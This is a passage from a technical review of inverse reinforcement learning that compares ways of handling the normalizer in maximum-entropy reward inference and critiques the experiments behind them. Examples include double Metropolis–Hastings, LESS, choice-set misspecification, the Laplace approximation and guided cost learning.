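where the sums run over the auxiliary and demonstrated controls. With 100 controls, a proposed move from θ = 4 to θ′ = 5 succeeds about 18% of the time, compared with 26% if the software knew Z exactly. Larger moves suffer more. Park and Haran describe a remedy that moves y through a series of intermediate distributions between θ′ and θ.

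### An inner chain for the auxiliary trajectory

The proof requires y to come exactly from the model distribution. Exact sampling methods exist for some statistical models, but Park and Haran say constructing one is not trivial in general. Double Metropolis–Hastings, which they credit to Liang (2010), instead uses the last state of a second Markov chain as y.

Hoegerman and Losey apply this to robot learning. Their inner chain starts at a randomly chosen demonstration, proposes a nearby trajectory, and accepts it with probability min(1, exp(β × the change in reward under θ′)). After a fixed number of iterations, the current trajectory becomes y. The robot needs a model to predict the outcome of each proposed trajectory. On the cup problem, the method took 20% longer than the sampling and maximum baselines for the same number of outer iterations.

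Hoegerman and Losey describe the method as learning the reward asymptotically, but Park and Haran point out that it is inexact unless the inner chain's length also goes to infinity. They suggest using an inner length of about five times the size of the data, then checking that doubling it doesn't change the result.

With one demonstration, if the inner chain takes no steps, y is the demonstration itself, the rewards in A cancel, and the posterior equals the prior. A short chain therefore tends to make the robot learn too little, which is safer than a confident posterior in the wrong place. Suppose that, in the squared-control example, the auxiliary controls' mean square is on average halfway between the demonstrated value and the model's. For small proposals, this halves the log-likelihood, so 100 controls give about the same posterior as 50 should.

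Sampling can still miss decisive evidence. If a person demonstrates route A ten times and the inner chain never leaves A, the bonus for route B never enters the acceptance ratio, so its posterior stays the same as its prior. Computing Z exactly gave odds of 22,000 to 1.

The adaptive exchange algorithm, also covered by Park and Haran, avoids the inexactness by building a library of samples from the model at many fixed values of θ. It draws y from this library with importance weights, and the draws approach the correct distribution as the library grows. Storage can be a serious problem, but for weighted-sum rewards the library only has to hold each trajectory's features. The algorithm still has to estimate the normalizers at the fixed values, up to a common factor. The fixed values also have to cover the plausible rewards, which gets harder as the number of weights grows.

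### One auxiliary trajectory for several demonstrations

For K independent demonstrations, Hoegerman and Losey's printed rule still draws only one auxiliary trajectory, and uses it K times:

A = [P(θ′)/P(θ)] · exp(β Σᵢ [R(τᵢ, θ′) − R(τᵢ, θ) + R(y, θ) − R(y, θ′)])

All the normalizers cancel in the formula, but the rule is exact only for K = 1. The sampler produces y with probability P(y | θ′), but the formula uses P(y | θ′) to the power K. Detailed balance with a single y requires the ratio P(y | θ)/P(y | θ′) to appear only once, which would leave a factor of (Z(θ)/Z(θ′)) to the power K − 1.

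A case with two possible trajectories, A and B, shows the size of the error. Under θ₁, exp(R) is 1 for both trajectories, so A has probability ½. Under θ₂, exp(R) is 3 for A and 1 for B, so A has probability ¾. The two rewards have equal prior probability, β = 1, and the algorithm always proposes switching to the other reward.

Suppose the person demonstrates A twice. The exact odds in favour of θ₂ are (¾ ÷ ½)² = 2.25. Under the printed rule, the algorithm accepts every move from θ₁ to θ₂. For a move back, the auxiliary trajectory y is equally likely to be A or B, and the algorithm accepts the move with probability 1 if y is A and 1/9 if y is B. The average is 5/9, so the chain settles at odds of 9/5, or 1.8. With two independent auxiliary trajectories, the algorithm accepts moves back with probability 4/9, which gives the correct odds of 2.25.

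| Demonstrations of A | Exact odds for θ₂ | Odds under the printed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 58 | 2.0 |

However many times the person demonstrates A, the odds under the printed rule never exceed 2.

Hoegerman and Losey's simulations used three demonstrations per person, but their θ was continuous and they proposed values near the current one, which reduces the error. For very small proposals, only the average of the log acceptance ratio matters, and reusing one trajectory K times doesn't change that average. But the proposals have to get smaller as K grows, which slows exploration of the posterior.

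The simple fix is to draw K independent auxiliary trajectories, one for each demonstration. This matches Cornish and Wang's statement of the algorithm, in which the synthetic data come from the same likelihood as the whole observed data set. It takes K inner chains per proposal, but they can run in parallel. When a person makes a series of corrections that build on one another, the problem doesn't arise if the inner chain samples a whole series at a time, because the series then counts as one observation with one normalizer.

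### Networks that output the posterior

All these methods run new chains for each set of demonstrations. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, instead do the sampling in advance. They assume that the person wants to reach some goal state g, so inferring the reward means inferring g. In simulation, they train a policy that can pursue any goal while keeping its actions somewhat random. A second network then learns to predict the goal from the trajectory, by maximising the average of log q(g | τ) over simulated pairs of goals and trajectories. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is

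q(g | τ) = P(g) P(τ | g) / P(τ)

which is the exact posterior for the simulated policy. P(τ | g) includes the division by that goal's normalizer, but nobody ever calculates it.

The earlier example of moving a box shows how this happens. People with objective θ₁ slide the box 79% of the time, and people with θ₂ do so 21% of the time. If a simulator produces equal numbers of people with each objective, 79% of the slides it records come from θ₁. A network that learns this frequency has learned the effect of both normalizers.

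Wantlin and colleagues use a two-state problem to show why an earlier method, which infers the reward from the states a person visits, can fail. A person in room 1 keeps trying a door to room 2, which opens half the time and allows no return. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the person spends two thirds of their discounted time in room 1, so the earlier method infers that they want to be there. A network trained on simulated behaviour can avoid this mistake, because a policy for staying in room 1 would rarely try the door.

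The approach assumes that the simulator is accurate, that the policy is close to optimal for every goal, and that real people choose goals with the same frequencies as in training. It also assumes that people are about as random as the policy. If they are noisier, the network will treat their mistakes as stronger evidence of their goals than they are. Wantlin and colleagues fix the weight on randomness, β, at 0.00001, and changing it would require new training.

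The network is also limited because it multiplies together Gaussian predictions, one from each state and action. Wantlin and colleagues show that the true posterior also splits into a product over time steps, but a product of Gaussians has only one peak. If someone is heading towards two objects in the same direction, the network can't represent a belief that they want one or the other and nothing in between.

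The consistency proof also doesn't directly apply to the network that the printed algorithm trains. The proof requires each training trajectory to come with the goal that the policy was pursuing, but the algorithm takes its training goals from later states in the recorded trajectory, some of which the policy only passed through.

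## The view that all possible trajectories are the wrong set to compare with

Some researchers doubt that the exact Z(θ) is the right ideal, although the approaches described so far treat it as one even when they drop or approximate it. A person carrying a mug has probably not considered every trajectory that the integral includes, and may not prefer a route just because there are many slightly different ways to follow it. If so, even an exact value of Z(θ) could lead to the wrong reward.

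### Near-copies of one route

Suppose a person can go left or right around an obstacle and likes both routes equally. Luce's rule gives each route a probability of 50%. Now add two more routes on the right that barely differ from the existing one. The rule gives all four routes equal probability, so the predicted chance of going left falls to 25%, although the left route is as good as before. This is the duplicates problem, which economists have discussed since 1960.

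Bobu and colleagues argue that continuous trajectory spaces inherently have this problem. Every trajectory has a continuum of near-copies, but a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles has fewer than a path through open space.

The effect is extreme for long movements. Suppose the best movements on the left and right earn the same reward, but the right side is roomier, so each control can vary by 10% more there. With 100 controls, the volume on the right is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times the volume on the left. The maximum entropy model therefore predicts that people almost never go left. If they go left half the time, the model fits this only if the left route gets a reward bonus of about 9.5, when the true bonus is zero.

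People can have a real preference for roomy routes, though, because staying on a narrow path takes more care. In Dvijotham and Todorov's linearly solvable problems, the control cost accounts for that care. The objection therefore depends on whether people choose routes partly by how much precision each route requires.

### Dividing by the density of similar trajectories

Bobu and colleagues' alternative, called LESS, adapts a rule in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as the colour of a car, and then chooses among the options that have it. LESS uses a trajectory's whole feature vector as its attribute. Trajectories with identical features then count as one option and share its probability. Since continuous trajectories rarely have identical features, LESS uses a measure of similarity s instead:

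p(τ | θ) ∝ exp(R(τ, θ)) / d(τ), with d(τ) = ∫ s(Φ(τ), Φ(τ′)) dτ′

Here s is a Gaussian function of the distance between two feature vectors, with width σ, so d(τ) measures how crowded the feature space is around τ. If σ is very large, all trajectories count as similar, d is constant, and the model reduces to the ordinary one. If σ is very small, dividing by d cancels the density of trajectories, so the model counts volume uniformly over the achievable features.

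The software chooses σ by maximising the likelihood of a sample of trajectories under a smoothed density. (As printed, this formula has no maximum, because it counts each trajectory as its own neighbour and so always favours a smaller σ. Leaving each trajectory out of its own sum would fix this.)

LESS still needs an integral over trajectories for the normalizer, and another to find d for each trajectory. Bobu and colleagues replace both with sums over samples. For small σ, the normalizer reduces to an integral over achievable features, which has three dimensions instead of 700 if the task has three features. But computing that integral requires working out which combinations of features the arm can achieve.

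Counting uniformly over features can also distort the estimate, as sorting trajectories into equal bins did. The result depends on which features the designer lists and in what units, even if the person doesn't care about some of them.

### Tests of LESS

Bobu and colleagues tested whether near-copies attract people. They recruited 80 participants online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant chose among routes drawn on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good route on each side of the obstacle. The other group, of 37 people, saw two extra routes on the right.

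| | Share choosing left |
|---|---|
| One good route on each side, observed | 47.5% |
| Two extra routes on the right, observed | 41% |
| Same, predicted by the ordinary (Boltzmann) model | 23% |
| Same, predicted by LESS | 47.5% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, both predictions were calculated as if the 47.5% were exact, and it came from only about 40 people. Allowing for its sampling error reduces the Boltzmann prediction's gap from the observed share from 2.5 standard errors to about 1.9. The LESS prediction was also calculated as if the three routes on the right were complete duplicates, so the study didn't test the similarity formula. Participants favoured one of those three routes, which neither model predicted.

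The study is moderately good evidence that people don't choose near-copies in proportion to their number. It is weaker evidence about movement, because participants picked from a few drawings instead of producing a trajectory.

Bobu and colleagues then simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model. Inference was more accurate when it used the model that had generated the data. Any correct likelihood should have this advantage, so the result favours LESS only if people behave as LESS predicts.

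The simulations also show that the models weigh evidence differently. The Boltzmann model gives much less weight to a demonstration in a crowded region of feature space than to one in a sparse region, because many similar trajectories contribute to the normalizer. In one case, some demonstrations suggested that the person wanted to avoid both obstacles, and two others suggested that they cared about only one. Those two lay in a more crowded region, so the Boltzmann model gave them almost no weight and inferred the right answer with high confidence, whereas LESS did not clearly favor either answer. Bobu and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann model would have inferred the wrong answer with high confidence if those two had been in the sparse region instead.

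In the final experiment, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm carrying a mug. Their true rewards were unknown, so Bobu and colleagues measured consistency, meaning how little the posterior changed when they sampled a different set of alternative trajectories. When people had to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, and no different with 300 or 1,000. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They suggest that a pooled set usually includes a demonstration in a sparse region, which dominates the Boltzmann posterior whichever alternatives are sampled. Consistency does not measure accuracy, since a method that ignored the demonstrations would be perfectly consistent.

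### Options the person did not have

Some trajectories may not belong in the comparison. A person's choice set contains the options they could have chosen, given their abilities and what they noticed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

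Freedman and colleagues simulated people who choose the best route in their choice set, on grids where some squares contain lava. They measured regret as the reward a robot loses by assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one. A negative value means that the wrong set helped. The "best option" in this table is the best route in either set:

| Robot's assumed set | Is the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
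|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The regrets of 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Although any particular error can still do harm, Freedman and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and any pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped.

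The largest regret occurs when the demonstration is the worst trajectory in the robot's assumed set. Suppose a person can choose only between two bad routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's set contains that route and only better alternatives, the robot will infer that the person likes lava. Such errors are rare but severe. The median regret was zero in every row of the table, while a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the mean of 2.06.

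Even one wrongly included option can matter. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also contained a route that avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. The regret was 0.67.

### Assuming too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because that makes the most harmful kind of mismatch less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. They consider people who steer an assistive robot arm with a joystick and can't keep a cup of coffee upright. If the robot assumes they could have kept it upright, it will learn to spill coffee.

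Their main argument concerns the worst case when people always choose their best available trajectory. A trajectory that is best in the person's full choice set is also best in any smaller set that contains it. A robot that assumes too few options therefore never rules out the true reward, and at worst it learns nothing. If it assumes too many, it may become certain of a wrong reward.

Jonnavittula and Losey also conclude that assuming too many options makes a robot overconfident. Freedman and colleagues' simulations, in which the robot allowed for imperfect choices, tended to show the reverse. Both results are possible when β is finite. In the earlier example of moving a box, including the shove off the far edge raised the evidence factor for θ₁ from 1.8 to 3.7. Then adding a second, nearly identical way to slide the box would lower it to 2.5.

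The worst-case guarantee also fails for finite β. Suppose a person dislikes both tilt and effort, with a cost of 3 × tilt + effort. They demonstrate a movement with tilt 1 and effort 1, and the robot compares it only with a movement with tilt 2 and effort 0. At β = 1, the demonstration has a probability of 0.88 under the true cost, but 0.98 under a cost of 3 × tilt − effort, which rewards effort. After 20 such demonstrations, the odds are about 9 to 1 that the person likes effort.

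This matters because Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm deliberately includes lazier movements. It generates alternatives to each demonstration in three ways:

- adding small random deformations
- finding a similar movement that needs fewer joystick inputs
- finding a similar movement with steadier inputs

The normalizer is then a short sum over the demonstrations and these alternatives, which the software can compute exactly. Demonstrations alone would take too long to reveal people's limits. For example, someone with β = 5 who can either tilt the cup or flip it over has at most a 29% chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations.

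Ten students tested the algorithm on a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. The algorithm estimated the reward weights more accurately than either a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything or one that used only random deformations. Participants also preferred it. But the experimenters had designed the controls so that nobody could fully demonstrate the desired behaviour, so the assumption of full ability was bound to be wrong. If a skilled person tilted the cup slightly on purpose, the same algorithm might infer that they wanted it upright.

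Neither general rule about which way to err has strong support. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, assuming too many options when the person has the best option appears to help by only 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.1. Knowing what a particular person can do with a particular interface is more useful than either rule.

### Fitting the policy first

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) keeps the assumption of exponential choice but avoids the integral over trajectories. It first estimates the person's policy π(u | x), the probability of each control in each state, and recovers the reward afterwards. With discount factor γ, rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

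r(x, u) = log π(u | x) + V(x) − γ E[V(x′)]

The demonstrations determine π but not V. Every bounded V gives a reward that produces the same behaviour, including V = 0, for which the reward is log π. To choose among these rewards, the analyst must fix the average reward in each state under some reference distribution over controls, for instance by assuming that doing nothing has zero reward. V then satisfies a linear equation, which the analyst can solve by ordinary regression.

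In the squared-control example, fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations gives log π(u) = −2u² plus a constant. If the reward at u = 0 is zero, then r(u) = −2u², so θ = 4. The fitted Gaussian is already normalized. For the robot arm, each density would be over the seven torques of one step instead of all 700.

The assumption that determines the reward can be strong. If doing nothing always earns zero, holding a cup still at a bad tilt earns as much as holding it upright. The assumption doesn't affect comparisons between policies while the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, but it can affect what a robot does when the reward is used with a different arm.

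The method also needs plenty of data on every control that matters. Its error bound grows as the probability of the rarest control falls, so it is difficult to learn from a nearly optimal person, who hardly ever makes certain movements. In simulations with five-dimensional states, 40 possible actions and 2,500 trajectories, its mean squared error in the reward was below 0.5, while an earlier method using a single reference action had an error above 4. Few robots have thousands of demonstrations, and these tests didn't include continuous controls.

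Fitting the policy first doesn't answer the duplicates objection. For any policy that gives every control a positive probability, some reward can explain it. If people ignore how wide a route is, the method will still attribute their behaviour to a preference for narrower routes. Extending the method to continuous controls also requires a reference measure.

### Relying on the conditions for optimality

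Wang, Zhang and Ringh drop the assumption of exponential choice. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) assumes that the person always takes an optimal action, that the dynamics are known, and that the cost is a weighted sum θ·φ(x, u) of known features. If V(x) is the lowest expected future cost from x, the extra cost of applying control u and acting optimally afterwards is

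ψ(x, u) = θ·φ(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)] − V(x)

This is never negative and is zero for an optimal control. The estimator chooses θ and V to minimize the average of ψ over the demonstrations, while keeping ψ non-negative for every state and control. It also requires the integral of ψ over all states and controls to be at least 1, which rules out a cost of zero.

Wang and colleagues approximate ψ and V with polynomials and solve a convex problem, which has no poor local solutions. They prove that the demonstrated policy's excess cost under the learned cost function goes to zero as the polynomial degree and the number of demonstrations grow. The weights also converge to the true ones if those are unique up to scale.

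Minimising ψ amounts to minimising regret, as in the method based on the best trajectory's value. This is correct if the person is perfectly optimal, but human variability brings back the same bias. With the earlier shoulder and wrist demonstrations, and the same limits on both joints, the estimator would again put all the weight on the wrist.

High dimensions remain a problem too. The arm and box have 33 state and control variables. A polynomial of degree four in these variables has 66,045 coefficients, and one of degree six has about 3.3 million. The benchmark systems, such as an inverted pendulum, were much smaller.

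A follow-up, *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems under noisy observations* (2026), allows for measurement error with a known distribution. Before fitting the cost function, its method removes the effect of the noise from the averages it needs, such as the mean square of each control. The method also covers deterministic dynamics, which the 2025 paper's assumptions excluded. Wang and colleagues call the maximum entropy model's assumption about behaviour strong and not always valid.

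The two methods explain the squared-control data differently. Under the maximum entropy model, the controls' mean square of 0.25 comes from the person's imprecision, which gives θ = 4. If the sensor is known to add noise with a variance of 0.25, the 2026 method attributes all of the spread to the sensor, which implies that the person always chose u = 0. The recorded controls alone can't show which explanation is right.

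### Changing the reference measure

Defenders of the maximum entropy model can accept much of this criticism and keep the model. Snoswell and colleagues' version already includes a reference distribution q(τ) that multiplies exp(R). Setting q(τ) proportional to 1/d(τ) gives LESS exactly, because d doesn't depend on θ. A choice set is also a reference distribution, with q equal to zero for every trajectory outside the set.

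Existing algorithms need only modest changes to use a different q. Boularias and colleagues' importance weights already include a q, and Langevin sampling only requires adding the gradient of log q, when it exists. In the exchange algorithm, q cancels from the acceptance ratio, but the auxiliary trajectories must be drawn from the trajectory distribution that includes the new q.

This reply works only if the same q applies to every candidate reward. But people may group trajectories by what they care about. Two routes that tilt the mug the same way are nearly the same to someone who cares only about tilt, but not to someone who also wants to keep the mug away from a laptop. The similarity measure would then depend on θ, so no fixed q could represent it. The available options can also change during a task, for example when each correction depends on the one before.

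An analyst who fits q freely to the same demonstrations used to infer the reward can also make any reward fit them. For any reward R and observed distribution P, setting q(τ) proportional to P(τ) exp(−R(τ)) reproduces P exactly. Evidence for q therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of what a person can physically do, or a separate test like the one in which Bobu and colleagues measured people's preference for left or right before adding near-copies.

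## What experiments show about the normalizer's accuracy and the learned reward

A more accurate Z(θ) won't necessarily give a more accurate reward if people don't compare their movement with every possible trajectory. Few experiments test directly whether it does, because nobody can compute the exact Z(θ) for a realistic task or observe a person's true reward. Researchers instead simulate people whose rewards they know, assign rewards to real people, or measure how well they can predict or control movement with a learned reward.

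### Does a more accurate normalizer give a better reward?

Hoegerman and Losey made the most direct comparison of ways to handle the normalizer Z, using three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes a box, closes a door or pours coffee. Each reward traded off two features, such as how far the box moves and how far the arm travels. For each task, they gave 100 simulated people random weights and drew three demonstrations per person from the maximum entropy model. The robot then inferred the weights in four ways: ignoring Z, estimating it from samples, replacing it with the best trajectory's value, and using double Metropolis–Hastings, which makes the normalizers cancel. They measured error as the distance between the true weights and the posterior mean.

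Every experiment was run at both β = 5 and β = 25. Below 5, the simulated people acted almost at random, and above 25 they always chose the best trajectory. Double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest average error in every task at both levels, and dropping Z had the highest. In the pushing task at β = 5, paired tests favoured double Metropolis–Hastings over dropping Z (t(99) = 7.8), sampling (t(99) = 3.0) and the maximum (t(99) = 3.7).

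With 100 people, a paired t of 3.0 means that the average difference in error is 0.30 of its standard deviation across people. If the differences are roughly normal, double Metropolis–Hastings did better than sampling for about 62 people in 100, better than the maximum for 64, and better than dropping Z for 78. So dropping Z clearly increased the error, while the choice among the other three methods made only a modest difference for any one person. The maximum should work best for people as consistent as those at β = 25, but its error was still higher there, which fits the earlier point that it ignores the width of the peak however large β is.

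These simulations test the computation but not the model of human behavior. If the weights come from the robot's prior and the demonstrations from its assumed model, the exact posterior mean has the lowest possible expected squared error. A method that gets closer to the exact posterior will therefore tend to have lower error, whether or not real people behave like the model. The robot also had an accurate simulator of each task. Because the model's normalizer is intractable, the demonstrations had to come from some sampler. If that sampler made errors similar to those of double Metropolis–Hastings' inner chain, the comparison would not reveal them.

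Hoegerman and Losey's user study is more realistic, because ten people physically corrected a real robot arm. Each person taught three tasks with three or four features, using three sets of weights per task. The researchers knew what the robot should learn because they chose the weights and showed each person the ideal motion first. Every method used the same recorded corrections, so differences in the results came from the inference alone. When the methods treated the corrections as building on one another, double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error and regret than each alternative (p < .001).

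Treating the corrections as dependent also lowered the error for all methods (F(1,29) = 10.1). The p-value for this F is about .004, not the printed p < .001. The analysis seems to have counted 30 pairs of person and task as separate units, since it has 29 degrees of freedom. With the ten people as units, the same F would give a p-value of about .01, which is still fairly convincing. But the dependent version changes the model of the person as well as the normalizer, because it penalises large changes between successive corrections. Participants often seemed to be fixing what had gone wrong in their previous correction, so part of the gain probably came from modelling their behaviour better.

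The study has two other weaknesses. People who have just watched the ideal motion may copy it rather than weigh alternatives, as the model assumes they do. And with a few preset objectives and little data, a biased method can look better than an exact one. In the squared-control example with a flat prior, three controls with a mean square of 0.25 give a posterior mean of 6.7 with the exact Z. A sampler with half the correct variance gives 4.7, which is closer to the true value of 4. With a hundred controls, the exact method is clearly better (see the earlier table).

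In the point-mass test of guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues drew 40 demonstrations from four Gaussian distributions, one for each starting position. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the algorithm's trajectories and the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps. The divergence was 230.66 when the importance weights used the demonstrations' true density and 272.71 when they used a Gaussian fitted to the demonstrations.

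Finn and colleagues describe a divergence of 230.66 as very close to the true distribution, but it amounts to 2.3 per time step. Shifting the mean of a single Gaussian variable by two standard deviations gives a divergence of 2. The two incomplete versions described earlier are more informative, because each lacks only one component. The trajectories varied far too much without the importance weights and didn't vary at all without the entropy term. This is good evidence that a badly estimated normalizer distorts the spread of the learned behaviour. The average behaviour seems much less sensitive, since the mean was about right in every version.

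A comparison by Ghanem and colleagues happens to test whether importance weights matter when the sampler stays the same. They ran each method 12 times per task. Guided cost learning weights its samples, while ML-IRL, the 2022 method by Zeng and others, compares plain averages. The scores are the average reward during training, on a scale where the expert scores 1:

| | Balancing a pole | Driving up a hill | Running robot | Hopping robot |
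|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.92 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| ML-IRL | 0.94 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 0.65 |
| Ghanem and colleagues' method | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The first two rows differ by much less than the spread between runs, so the weights made little difference here. Ghanem and colleagues' method also uses plain averages, so its lead more likely comes from its faster update rule than from its treatment of the normalizer. SQIL, an imitation method that doesn't estimate a normalizer, also scored 0.80 on the hopping robot, so a high score is weak evidence that a learned reward is accurate.

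### Is local accuracy enough?

Levine and Koltun tested their Laplace method on a simulated navigation task. The true reward had a peak in the centre of a plane, four pits around it and a penalty on large steps. The algorithms had to find weights for 25 Gaussian features on a grid and for the step penalty. The example paths were either globally optimal or improved by a local optimizer from a random start. To score a learned reward, Levine and Koltun computed the globally optimal path under it from each of 32 new starting points and measured the loss in true reward. They repeated each test eight times.

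The Laplace method converged to the correct policy from either globally or locally optimal examples. The maximum entropy method on a grid didn't converge from locally optimal examples, however many it received. This is good evidence that local information can be enough to learn a reward that works globally. It is weaker evidence against the exact normalizer, because the coarse grid also hurt the maximum entropy method's results.

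The test also leaves out human variability, since the examples were optimized paths without noise. If an example is exactly at a peak of a weighted-sum reward, the gradient is zero and scaling up all the weights always raises the Laplace likelihood. The score doesn't depend on that scale, so the experiment can't show whether the method would recover the scale from human demonstrations.

Levine and Koltun made a simulated planar arm task harder by adding links to the arm. The grid method became intractable beyond two links, and the computing time of Dvijotham and Todorov's method grew exponentially. The Laplace method still learned good rewards as links were added. However, the larger tasks had no exact method for comparison, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost to the approximation.

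They also learned three driving styles from sixteen 13-second human demonstrations in a simulator, and compared paths from the learned rewards with demonstrations they had held back:

| Style | | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind others (s) | Time close in front of others (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
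| | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The learned rewards captured the differences between the styles, although the one for tailgating produced driving 18 km/h slower than the human tailgater's. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, and many rewards could produce similar averages. Levine and Koltun had no other method to compare with on this task, because grid-based methods couldn't handle it.

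Xu and colleagues did compare the Laplace method with alternatives on real driving. One data set contained 44,000 four-second trajectories from a Massachusetts highway, and the other, called NGSIM, contained 96,512 five-second trajectories in denser traffic. The cost was a weighted sum of ten features, such as the distance to the lane centre and to the nearest obstacle. The figures are root mean square errors in predicted position, in metres:

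| Method | Massachusetts, after 3 s | NGSIM, after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.023 | 4.919 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.987 | 4.530 |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | 0.977 | 2.360 |
| Best trajectory, found by a trajectory optimizer | 0.786 | 1.874 |
| Best trajectory, found by gradient descent | 0.660 | 2.138 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.637 | 1.860 |

Langevin sampling had 35% less error than the Laplace method on the Massachusetts data and 59% less on NGSIM. Xu and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation isn't accurate enough for these costs. They may well be right, because several of the features are distances or norms, which have corners unless the designer squares them, and the approximation does badly there. But the Laplace method barely improved on the assumption that cars keep a constant velocity, so some other problem with the features or the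 fitting could also explain its larger error.

The same table contains little evidence that a better normalizer leads to better predictions. Replacing the samples with the best trajectory ignores the spread of the model distribution, yet it came within 4% of Langevin sampling on the Massachusetts data and within 1% on NGSIM. Both versions learned far more useful cost functions than the Laplace method.

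Root mean square error also penalises a model for having the right amount of variability. In the squared-control example, people's controls have a standard deviation of 0.5. Always predicting u = 0 gives an error of 0.5, while drawing predictions from the correct model gives 0.71, because the predictions vary independently of people's controls. A method with the wrong θ can therefore have a lower error than one with the correct θ.

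More Langevin steps reduced the error on the Massachusetts data, from 0.845 metres with two steps to 0.709 with 16 and 0.636 with 64. Xu and colleagues used the same number of steps for training and prediction, so better sampling may have improved the learned cost, or the extra steps may just have moved each prediction further from its starting point.

The NGSIM results are also limited by the data, which contain positions but no controls. Xu and colleagues inferred the controls by fitting a model of a car. The fitted positions differed from the recorded ones by 0.97 metres, more than the Langevin method's reported error after three seconds. All the single-car predictions also relied on knowing the other cars' future paths.

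### Guided cost learning on a real robot

Finn and colleagues' robot experiments show what can happen when a cost is accurate only near the trajectories used to train it. A robot had to use one seven-joint arm to put a plate in a particular slot of a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated both tasks by guiding the arm. The plate task succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot. The pouring score was the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

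| | Relative entropy learning | Guided cost learning, jointly trained policy | Guided cost learning, cost optimized afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine cost | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Relative entropy learning estimates Z from a fixed set of samples, whereas guided cost learning keeps improving its sampler. On the pouring task, guided cost learning scored 84.7% and relative entropy learning scored 10%, but this difference doesn't come from the cost functions alone. Guided cost learning trains a controller along with the cost, and that controller did the pouring. Relative entropy learning produces only a cost, so someone has to train a controller on it afterwards. When a new controller had to learn from the finished cost of guided cost learning, it scored 34%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 10%. The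 gap between those two scores is about four almonds, at two cup positions.

The dish result is stronger, because guided cost learning still scored 100% when a new controller learned from the cost function it had learned. However, the test stayed close to the demonstrations, since the target slot lay between the nine positions that people had demonstrated.

Finn and colleagues say that the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost when this happens. That is sensible if the aim is to pour almonds, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cared about or to use the cost in another plan. The 34% may also understate the quality of the cost, since the new controller could have failed to optimize a good one.

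These results are consistent with Levine and Koltun's. Their navigation reward was a weighted sum of 26 known features, so what the algorithm learned near one path constrained the reward elsewhere. The pouring cost was a neural network with thousands of parameters, so data near the demonstrations constrain it much less further away. Local accuracy may be enough for a simple cost with good features but not for a flexible one.

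Pouring also required a flexible cost function. Both methods scored zero with what Finn and colleagues call an affine cost, which was a quadratic function of the raw inputs without a neural network's learned features. The penalties on the network mattered too. In a simulated peg-insertion task, guided cost learning failed to insert the peg without the penalty on sudden changes in the cost. Both cases used the same procedure to estimate Z.

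Fixed samplers also did worse on the simulated tasks, and giving them more samples generally didn't help. Finn and colleagues attribute this to the extra samples all coming from the same distribution. This supports using an adaptive sampler, but here too their method trained its policy together with the cost function, while the earlier methods had to optimize a policy after the cost function was learned.

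*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* measures how well a learned cost transfers when the true cost is known. Its algorithm, MO-IRL, used only the demonstration and its own latest trajectory in the partition function. On a simulated seven-joint arm, the resulting movement had a true cost 14% above the optimum. The better of two competing methods was 18% above it. When the experimenters moved the goal and the obstacles, the two methods' movements cost 2.0 and 2.2 times the optimum. (The true cost was itself a poor guide in the new scene, because its optimal movement hit an obstacle.)

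A very crude estimate of Z was therefore good enough to reproduce a noise-free demonstration. But the sampler alone can't explain MO-IRL's success. The method differs from its competitors in several ways, and it failed completely on a point-mass task without its step-size check, regularization and shortened trajectories.

### How much the form of the cost function matters

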